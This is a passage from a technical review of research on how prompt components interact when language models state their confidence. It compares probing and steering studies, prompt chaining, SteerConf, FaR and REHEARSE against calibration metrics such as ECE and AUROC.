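A prompt made of individually good parts may not work well, because a part that improves precision usually lowers recall, or the reverse. Of the 71 parts whose average effects the researchers estimated for GPT-5.4, only three raised both, each by 0.01. The rule that negative statements about particular people don't count, for example, raised precision by 0.11 and lowered recall by 0.13. That rule helps if a model labels too many texts as negative core beliefs. But if the prompt already contains another strict rule, adding this one could make the model miss too many of those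 beliefs, even if each rule has the same effect as it does alone.

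## Why might prompt components interfere inside the model?

Researchers can detect interference between two components from the scores of four prompts, but they need other evidence to explain it. They can look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. No study seems to have recorded activations while combining two prompt components and also scored calibration, so each explanation here relies on evidence from studies of related questions.

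### How researchers find and compare directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a way of changing all the numbers at once. If movement in some direction goes with higher stated confidence, researchers call it a confidence direction.

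Researchers can find such a direction by training a linear probe, a regression that predicts stated confidence from the activations. The probe's weights form the direction. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones, but the result also includes anything else that differs between the two groups, such as question length. To test whether a direction affects what the model writes, researchers add it to the activations as the model writes, a method called steering.

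Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to orthogonal. For Qwen2.5-7B, which uses 3,584 numbers per token, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions is under 0.02.

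Orthogonal directions can still carry related information. For example, the axes on a chart of people's heights and weights are at right angles, but taller people tend to weigh more.

### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) prompted models to solve a problem, to rate, without attempting it, their chance of solving it, or, in a joint prompt, to do both. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the abstract, they describe their main finding as consistent across all three, but they published geometric results only for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions.

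The model attempted each problem 50 times under the first prompt. A probe then predicted the model's success rate from its activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At layer 21, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. A second probe predicted stated confidence under the confidence-only prompt, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

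Because a single pair of directions could miss a connection, Miao and Ungar also extracted the ten best directions for each signal. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The correlation between the two sets of readings peaked at 0.40 and was weaker at most layers. This model's activations therefore contain information about whether an answer will be right, but the model makes little use of it when stating its confidence.

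Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a related separation in larger models. The models answered a question, rated their confidence, and in a later step decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, activations just after the answer predicted that decision with an AUROC of about 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66, and the two signals lay in roughly orthogonal directions. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across tests of eight models.

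A signal that a probe can detect may not affect what the model does. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic puzzle. Near the end of the model's reasoning, probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether it would succeed, but steering along the directions they found did not consistently improve its answers. Different methods also often found different directions.

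When Miao and Ungar steered Mistral-7B along the confidence direction, its average stated confidence on mathematics problems moved from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. They read the accuracy direction but did not steer with it.

### The "reasoning contamination effect"

Miao and Ungar tested whether the prompt changes the relationship between the confidence and accuracy signals, using new directions found by subtracting averages. Under the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. Under the joint prompt it was negative, reaching −0.63 at layer 15, so a step towards higher confidence was also a sizeable step towards lower accuracy. They named this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect".

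They hypothesize that models have had far more training in solving problems than in estimating their own chances of success. When a prompt requires both, a hard problem produces strong activations associated with effort. The model treats these as a sign of engagement rather than difficulty, so its confidence rises on the problems it is most likely to get wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that a request to reason directly damages a request for confidence, as this explanation would imply. The joint prompt asks for the confidence rating first and the solution second, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Any interference from reasoning would have to come from what the model computes as it reads the prompt. The request to solve the problem is therefore a more likely cause than the solving itself.

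The two prompts also end differently. The confidence-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", immediately before the rating, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer. Some of the change in geometry may come from the model being about to write different things at the two points compared. Miao and Ungar also recorded activations at the end of the reply and report that these gave similar steering directions, but they don't say whether the negative cosine appeared there too.

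Subtracting averages also makes it hard to tell whether opposed directions cause poor calibration or result from it. If a model gives high confidence to easy problems, both subtractions compare easy problems with hard ones, and the two directions point roughly the same way. If the joint prompt led the model to give high confidence to hard problems, this serious calibration failure would itself make the directions point opposite ways. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy under each prompt would show whether this happened.

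Miao and Ungar don't report that correlation, or ECE under the joint prompt. They say in their abstract that joint prompting worsens miscalibration, but they don't measure this directly. They only remark, without giving figures, that steering confidence under the joint prompt reduced accuracy. They have therefore shown the effect only in the activations of one base model, and its consequences for calibration are unknown.

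A follow-up gives the hypothesis little support. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) examined 409 trivia answers from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning was associated with lower stated confidence, with a correlation of −0.36 after controlling for question difficulty. Cacioli calls this consistent with reasoning contamination, but if effort inflated confidence, the correlation should be positive. Cacioli also gives a simpler explanation, that models write more about questions that are hard for them and are less confident about those questions.

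The same study has a much clearer case of a confidence request disrupting a task. When the models had to give their confidence as a percentage, they answered 59% to 76% of questions correctly. When they had to choose one of ten confidence classes instead, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The second prompt requested the likelihood that "the answer above" was correct, although the model had not given one yet, and it prohibited reasoning or explanation. Most of the models probably rated their confidence without answering the question. The wording of prompt components can evidently be enough to cause severe interference.

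### Reading accuracy in one pass and steering confidence in another

Miao and Ungar use the separate signals to correct the model's confidence ratings. In the first pass, the accuracy probe reads the activations for a problem and predicts the model's chance of solving it, say 40%. In the second pass, the model rates its confidence under the confidence-only prompt while the researchers steer the rating towards 40%. They choose the steering strength from a curve, fitted on separate problems, that shows the average confidence each strength produces. They then average 50 ratings and compare the result with the model's success rate over 50 attempts. The table gives ECE in percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

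| Model | Unsteered confidence | SteerConf | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

These large improvements are relevant to prompts because the researchers built the steering direction by comparing prompts. They asked for confidence under 11 versions of the prompt, ten of which included a note such as "You should be very cautious". For each problem, they subtracted the average activation under versions that produced confidence below 25% from the average under versions that produced more than 75%. At the end of the prompt, versions of the same problem differ only in their framing, although the researchers write that comparing them controls for framing. The steering direction therefore largely captures how an instruction about uncertainty changes the model's activations.

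Unlike a written instruction, steering can add a different amount of caution for each question, based on the probe's prediction. This may explain why steering did much better than SteerConf, which uses only the model's own answers and ratings.

The results don't show that keeping the two tasks apart was responsible. Testing that would require applying the same steering under the joint prompt. The ECE of the probe's prediction on its own would also be useful, because if the probe was already well calibrated, an application could report its prediction directly and skip the second pass.

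### When does a model form its confidence?

Most prompts ask for confidence after the answer, and there is better evidence about how models process these prompts internally. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the answer it had produced earlier and a request to rate that answer. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence before it reaches the request or only then.

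Researchers found that the model had largely determined its rating by the line break just after the answer. Steering the activations there changed the rating, and so did replacing them with activations from another question. Replacing the activations of a question with a high rating with those of a question with a low rating lowered the first question's rating, although its text and answer stayed the same. Steering just before the answer had no effect.

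The researchers also blocked the flow of information between tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the final token's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. The final token therefore seems to retrieve an evaluation that the model has already stored. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%, so the evaluation contains more than token probabilities.

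In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, information about confidence was spread across the reasoning, especially towards the end. Disrupting the line break alone made no difference, presumably because the model could get the information from elsewhere.

A prompt component could therefore change the stored evaluation or how the model turns that evaluation into a number. A worked example that changes the model's reasoning could do the first, and an instruction to be cautious could do either. Kumaran and colleagues asked which of the two changes when a model is told to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently", but they didn't test this. Their findings don't carry over directly to Miao and Ungar's joint prompt, where the model has to rate its confidence before there is an answer to evaluate.

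### Do the effects of two components add inside the model?

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, applied the two-by-two design to activations. Each of the four prompts combined a persona, either a special one such as Yoda or just "a thoughtful person", with a task, either a special one such as writing a haiku or a standard request for advice. Let $h_0$ be the activation with neither the special persona nor the special task, $h_X$ the activation with only the special persona, and $h_Y$ the activation with only the special task. For the prompt with both, Xu replaced the real activation with the additive prediction, $h_X + h_Y - h_0$, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the next ten tokens using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.

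For Gemma-2-2B at the last token of the prompt, the median change was only 0.0004 when Xu made the replacement at layer 6, but it grew to 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. It stayed smaller at the first token of the answer (0.049 at layer 14). Two small Qwen models showed a similar pattern. The effects of persona and task therefore seem to add almost exactly in early layers and less exactly in later ones.

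The early result is weaker evidence than it appears, because later layers can still draw on the persona's description elsewhere in the prompt, so a poor prediction at one token may do little harm. In another test, Xu counted answers containing words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. The unmodified model used such words in 16 of 24 answers. The count was 14 when Xu replaced one activation with the additive prediction, and 15 when Xu instead subtracted the persona's effect from that activation entirely. Only deleting the persona from the prompt reduced the count substantially, to one.

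Even if two components' effects on the activations add perfectly, their effects on stated confidence may not, because later layers are nonlinear. The models in Xu's study have only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the study didn't measure confidence. Worked examples and uncertainty instructions may also combine differently from personas and tasks.

### When one component has already done the work

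A simpler explanation, already suggested for MetaFaith's two instructions, is saturation, where the first component leaves little for the second to improve. Repeating the same instruction tests this most directly. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, asked seven models 300 medical questions, with an instruction to work through eight headed sections, such as the facts, the best alternative and what would change the answer. The instruction could appear in the system message, before the question, after it, or in any combination of these. With one copy, 90.2% of responses passed automatic checks on all eight sections. This rose to 93.2% with two copies and stayed there with three.

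The 100% ceiling on the pass rate explains only part of this. If each copy worked independently, a second would prevent about 90% of the failures that remain with one, and 99% of responses would pass. The second copy reduced failures by only 30%, so responses that fail with one copy tend to fail with two. Lavrenko also found that, as a side effect, the share of responses that settled on an answer too early, against the instruction, rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. Accuracy was 60.2% with either one copy or two. Lavrenko didn't ask for confidence estimates.

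Some evidence suggests saturation in the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, identified ten parts of Qwen2.5-3B that pushed it towards high ratings for wrong answers. They measured this push as the gap between the model's scores for high and low confidence numbers. Disabling the parts one at a time reduced the gap by a total of 20.3, but disabling all ten together reduced it by only 8.5, which suggests that they share pathways. If two instructions both act through those pathways, their combined effect on confidence might also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

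The same study shows that a single intervention can overshoot. Steering these parts at a strength of 0.5 cut the model's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, but at 0.8 the ECE was 0.170. If two instructions together had the same effect as the stronger steering, they would appear to interfere because of the overshoot described earlier.

### What each explanation predicts for a combined prompt

| Explanation | Prediction for a combined prompt | Test on calibration |
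|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem and rating confidence compete | Adding a request to solve makes confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even if the rating comes first | None; Miao and Ungar compared activations, not calibration scores |
| One component changes the stored evaluation and the other changes how the model reports it | The two effects on confidence roughly add, though the total may overshoot | None |
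| Effects add in early layers and interact in later ones | Activations match the additive prediction at first, but stated confidence doesn't | None; Xu measured changes in the text |
| Saturation | A second component with the same aim changes confidence very little | Indirect; MetaFaith's two instructions fell short of their additive prediction, but overshoot could also explain that |
| The instructions contradict each other | The model neglects one of them, and rewording removes the shortfall | None that compares contradictory and compatible wordings in all four prompts |

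An experiment on an open-weight model could separate several of these explanations by running all four prompts and recording the stated confidence and the activation just after the answer. If the effect saturates, each component alone should move that activation towards lower confidence, and the two together should move it hardly any further. If the components overshoot, their shifts should add in full and average confidence should fall below accuracy. If they interact only in later layers, the early-layer activations should match the additive prediction but the stated confidence should not.

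It would also help to test the uncertainty instruction after the answer. A model processes text in order, so an instruction placed there can't change the evaluation already stored at the line break. If the instruction lowers confidence as much there as at the start of the prompt, it probably acts on how the model reports its confidence. A worked example that improves the evaluation itself would then be more likely to add to the instruction's effect.

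## Does splitting the work into separate steps avoid interference?

A developer can keep instructions from interfering within a prompt by giving the model one instruction at a time. They could also ask the same question under several prompts and combine the replies, or show the model a record of its past confidence errors in the hope that it will need fewer instructions. Researchers have tried all three approaches, but only one of the studies below compares separate steps with the same steps in a single prompt.

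### Facts first, then reflection

*Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at working in sequence. It draws on anchoring research, which suggests that people become less overconfident if they recall several facts before they start to reason. In FaR, the model first lists relevant facts, then names sources for them, reasons over what it has written, and finally answers. FaR gives these instructions in separate prompts, but each prompt includes all the text from the earlier steps.

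The main test used GPT-3 and 329 questions. The researchers averaged ECE over two measures of confidence: token probability, and the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer. ECE was 30.3 percentage points with a plain question, 29.6 with step-by-step reasoning, 26.0 with the best of the other methods and 22.8 with FaR. Most of FaR's gain over the plain question came from token probability, where ECE fell from 25.5 to 13.9. Token probability can change with the prompt even when the answer doesn't. The researchers left stated confidence out of this test; it had been the worst calibrated of the three measures they tried.

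They also removed steps from FaR, which produced a two-by-two test. Every version in the table begins by listing facts.

| ECE | No reflection | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | 26.4 | 28.4 |
| Sources | 29.5 | 22.8 |

Calibration got worse when the model only named its sources or only reflected, but it was best when the model did both. If the two effects had simply added together, the result would have been 31.5. The combination did 8.7 points better than that, which is the opposite of interference. Perhaps reflection helps more when the model can consider how reliable its sources are. But the test set is small, the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures, and the full version may have become the final design because it scored best.

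FaR also made GPT-3 more likely to add a caveat, such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence", which appeared in 8.8% of answers, compared with 3.9% under step-by-step reasoning. FaR's answers with a caveat were right 25% of the time and the rest 67% of the time, so GPT-3 seems to have added caveats roughly where it was more likely to be wrong. Some of that gap is automatic, because a reply that declines to answer counts as wrong.

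The gains did not carry over to every newer model. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retested FaR using models' stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.534 to 0.292 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.452 to 0.293 for Gemma-3-27B. It rose for two models that already reason before answering, from 0.101 to 0.106 for o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.194 for gpt-oss-20B. Gemma's accuracy also rose from 52% to 66%, so FaR may have helped it mainly by making it reason before answering.

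### Answering in one call and rating confidence in the next

The direct comparison between one prompt and several comes from Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. In their harshest test, a model gained one point for a right answer, lost eight for a wrong one, and scored nothing if it refused. If its chance of being right is $p$, answering pays only when

$$p - 8(1-p) > 0$$

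which means $p$ must be above 89%. The model therefore has to answer the question, estimate its confidence and work out whether answering is worth the risk.

Another test gave good reason to suspect that these tasks interfere with each other. A right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was the best choice at any level of confidence. When the researchers presented this as a gamble on four boxes, with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. When they applied the same scores to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. The models could evidently make the right choice, but often didn't when they also had a question to answer.

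Wu and colleagues then gave six models from 2024 the three tasks in two ways. A "stepwise" prompt listed all three tasks in order, while "prompt chaining" gave each task its own call and passed its result to the next call. The table shows the six models' average scores, using the eight-point penalty and three wordings of each prompt. A score of 1 would mean every answer was right.

| Dataset | ECE, one prompt → chained | Replies that calculated the expected score | Final score |
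|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.214 → 0.273 | 4% → 42% | −0.600 → −0.162 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.201 → 0.197 | 11% → 54% | −0.389 → 0.012 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.341 → 0.305 | 9% → 50% | −3.434 → −1.312 |

Chaining greatly improved the final scores. The larger change was that models did the calculation much more often. Better calibration does not explain the improvement. ECE fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, but the average over all 18 rose slightly, from 0.252 to 0.259.

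They may also have gained by refusing more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash's ECE on MedQA rose from 0.256 to 0.438 while its score improved from −1.414 to −0.537. It answered 73% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.27 of that ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. An underconfident model refuses more often, which helps when wrong answers are penalised so heavily. Refusing every question would have scored zero, which is higher than the average score with chaining on two of the three datasets. When a right answer gained four points and a wrong one lost only one, so that even guessing had a positive expected score, chaining lowered the average score on all three.

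The confidence call normally received only the letter of the chosen answer. Wu and colleagues also tried passing on the reasoning, which raised ECE on MMLU. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that some judges accept answers too readily after reading the reasoning. Passing only the letter also gave the better final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, a few of the margins are below 0.01, and one of the ten counts only if a minus sign in the table is a misprint, as another table in the paper suggests.

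Chaining may have worked because it hid the reasoning rather than because it separated the tasks. We can check this by averaging the six models' published MMLU scores for one wording of the prompts.

| Arrangement | Score, eight-point penalty | Score, four-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt listing the steps | −0.399 | 0.210 |
| Separate calls, reasoning passed on | −0.046 | 0.298 |
| Separate calls, only the letter passed on | 0.000 | 0.313 |

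Most of the improvement remains when the reasoning is passed on, so separate calls seem to help the decision, but they probably don't help calibration. On MMLU, passing only the answer letter between calls gave about the same ECE as the single prompt, and passing on the reasoning made ECE worse.

Chaining also helped two reasoning models. With the eight-point penalty on GPQA, it raised o3-mini's score from −1.94 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −0.23. With the four-point penalty, the two models scored −2.74 and −2.72 on the single prompt, almost the same as random guessing (−2.75). Something probably went wrong in that condition, so its results are best ignored.

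### Combining cautious and confident prompts

SteerConf runs contradictory instructions in separate prompts. Zhou and colleagues ask each question five times, with framings that range from "very cautious" to "very confident", and combine the five stated confidences into one:

$$c = \mu \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the five confidences, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa$ is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose the confidences are 50%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 80%, the agreement factor is 0.8 and the last factor is 0.84, so the combined confidence is 54%. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the method can lower the average confidence but never raise it, which suits an overconfident model.

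With step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf reduced average ECE over seven datasets from 29.8 to 12.7 points for GPT-3.5 and from 10.7 to 7.2 for GPT-4. The extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. On five of the datasets, asking GPT-3.5 the same question five times under one prompt gave an ECE of 18.7, compared with 11.7 for SteerConf. For Llama 3, the figures were 13.9 and 7.5. The two methods combine their samples differently, though, so SteerConf's advantage could come from that difference rather than from the framings. The Llama 3 figures also need caution, because the paper gives SteerConf's ECE on legal questions as 20.9 in one table and 3.3 in two others.

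The five framings also differ less in effect than their wording suggests. When GPT-3.5 answered without step-by-step reasoning, the "very cautious" prompt lowered its average confidence by 15 to 26 points, depending on the dataset. The "cautious" and "confident" prompts each changed it by less than two points, and the "confident" prompt slightly lowered it on every dataset. Most of the disagreement that the formula uses therefore comes from the "very cautious" prompt.

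SteerConf also uses the combined confidence to choose among the five answers, which lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Choosing the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8% with almost the same ECE (12.9 versus 12.6), so it looks like the better default.

SteerConf did less well when Miao and Ungar compared it with plain stated confidence on competition mathematics. It lowered ECE for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but raised it from 14.9 to 46.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Brier score worsened for all three, from 15.9 to 20.1 for Mistral, from 16.7 to 25.9 for Qwen and from 8.4 to 40.6 for Llama.

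Much of Llama's 46.3-point error with SteerConf must be overconfidence. Llama's other results in the paper imply that it solved about 31% of the problems, so excessive caution could cause an error of at most 31 points. The overconfidence suggests that the SteerConf prompts led Llama to give much higher ratings than the plain prompt did. As published, SteerConf asks for an answer and a confidence together, whereas the plain prompt told the model not to solve the problem. That difference may matter more than how the ratings were combined.

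### Asking the same question in different words

A milder form of aggregation varies only the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked models each trivia question 12 times, either in one wording or spread over several paraphrases. It treated a model as less certain the more its answers differed in meaning. The paper calls its measure calibration but reports AUROC, because the method produces an uncertainty score rather than a percentage that could be compared with accuracy.

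On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's AUROC rose from 0.835 with one wording to 0.874 with four. Six answers to six different paraphrases scored 0.849, slightly better than 12 answers to one wording, so adding a paraphrase helped more than adding a sample. The chat version of Llama 2 improved from 0.792 to 0.836 with six paraphrases, but the base version, which had no chat training, improved only from 0.875 to 0.881. Averaging over paraphrases can reduce the influence of an accidental wording, but it can't remove interference between two instructions that both appear in every paraphrase.

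### Giving the model a record of its errors

REHEARSE doesn't split the task at all. Instead, the model first plays a game in which it answers 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and states its confidence in each answer. With four options, a confidence of $c$ earns

$$30\log_2(4c) \text{ if right,} \qquad 30\log_2\!\left(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\right) \text{ if wrong}$$

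At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. This is a proper scoring rule, so honest reports earn the most on average. If a model's true chance of being right is 70%, reporting 70% earns an average of about 19 points per question, reporting 90% earns about 13, and reporting 99% loses about 14.

The researchers then put a record of the game before each new question. For every round, it lists the model's answer and confidence, the correct answer and the score, along with running averages and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT". The instruction "Let's think step by step" follows the question.

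Fang and colleagues tested the record and the step-by-step instruction separately and together. They used 500 questions from each of three datasets and repeated the tests with five random seeds. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence, along with additive predictions calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Neither | Record | Step by step | Both | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
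| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.087 | 0.084 |

For three models, the combined prompt's ECE came within 0.007 of the value predicted by adding the two components' separate effects, and for gpt-oss-20B it was lower than predicted. The results show no sign of substantial interference in ECE, even though both components share a prompt. Two-by-two tests of stated confidence against accuracy, like this one, are rare. For o3-mini, the record alone still did slightly better than both components together.

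The Brier score is less favourable, averaging 0.166 with both components, which is worse than the predicted 0.146. This doesn't necessarily mean the components conflict, because the Brier score improves more with the first reduction in overconfidence than with the second.

Most of REHEARSE's improvement in calibration comes from the step-by-step instruction rather than the record. Fang and colleagues report that REHEARSE cut average ECE by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130, but the step-by-step instruction alone cut it to 0.166. Much of that reduction came from better answers. On school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 13% at baseline to 82% with REHEARSE. Adding the record cut the remaining ECE by about a fifth, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.712 to 0.684 for o3-mini and from 0.736 to 0.701 for gpt-oss-20B, so these two models' confidence was closer to their accuracy on average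 but less useful for finding errors.

It's also unclear whether the models learned anything from their own mistakes. A record of 50 rounds contains 50 answered questions and many reminders that confident errors are penalized, either of which could lower confidence. Giving a model another model's record would help separate these explanations, as would a single sentence telling it that it tends to be overconfident.

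### Are the extra calls and labels worth it?

Prompt chaining takes three calls per question, FaR four rounds and SteerConf five calls. Paraphrase sampling took six or 12 answers, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. REHEARSE needs only one call per question after its game has been played once, but every call has to include the 50-round record. A fair comparison would give the single prompt the same budget, for example by running it three times and averaging the confidence. The tests of SteerConf and paraphrase sampling matched the number of samples, but the comparison of stepwise and chained prompts didn't.

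REHEARSE's game can't be scored without an answer key, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as needing no labelled calibration set. The key can come from a public dataset, whereas PRISM's correction needs human ratings of the kind of text being graded. The other methods here run without labels, but Llama's result with SteerConf shows why a developer should still check them on questions with known answers. Anyone with enough of these questions could also fit a simple rescaling of the model's confidence, which needs no extra calls and is the baseline a more elaborate method ought to beat.

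The case for splitting is weak so far for accuracy-based calibration. It is stronger for tasks where the model has to act on its confidence, because separate calls made models much more likely to do the necessary calculation. Mühlenbernd's prompts would be good for testing splitting on social judgements. One call could list possible reasons for the speaker's wording, and a second could rate the speaker with the worked example in view. If the two calls did better than the average of two runs of the combined prompt, even when the second call repeated the full instructions, the separation itself would probably be the cause.
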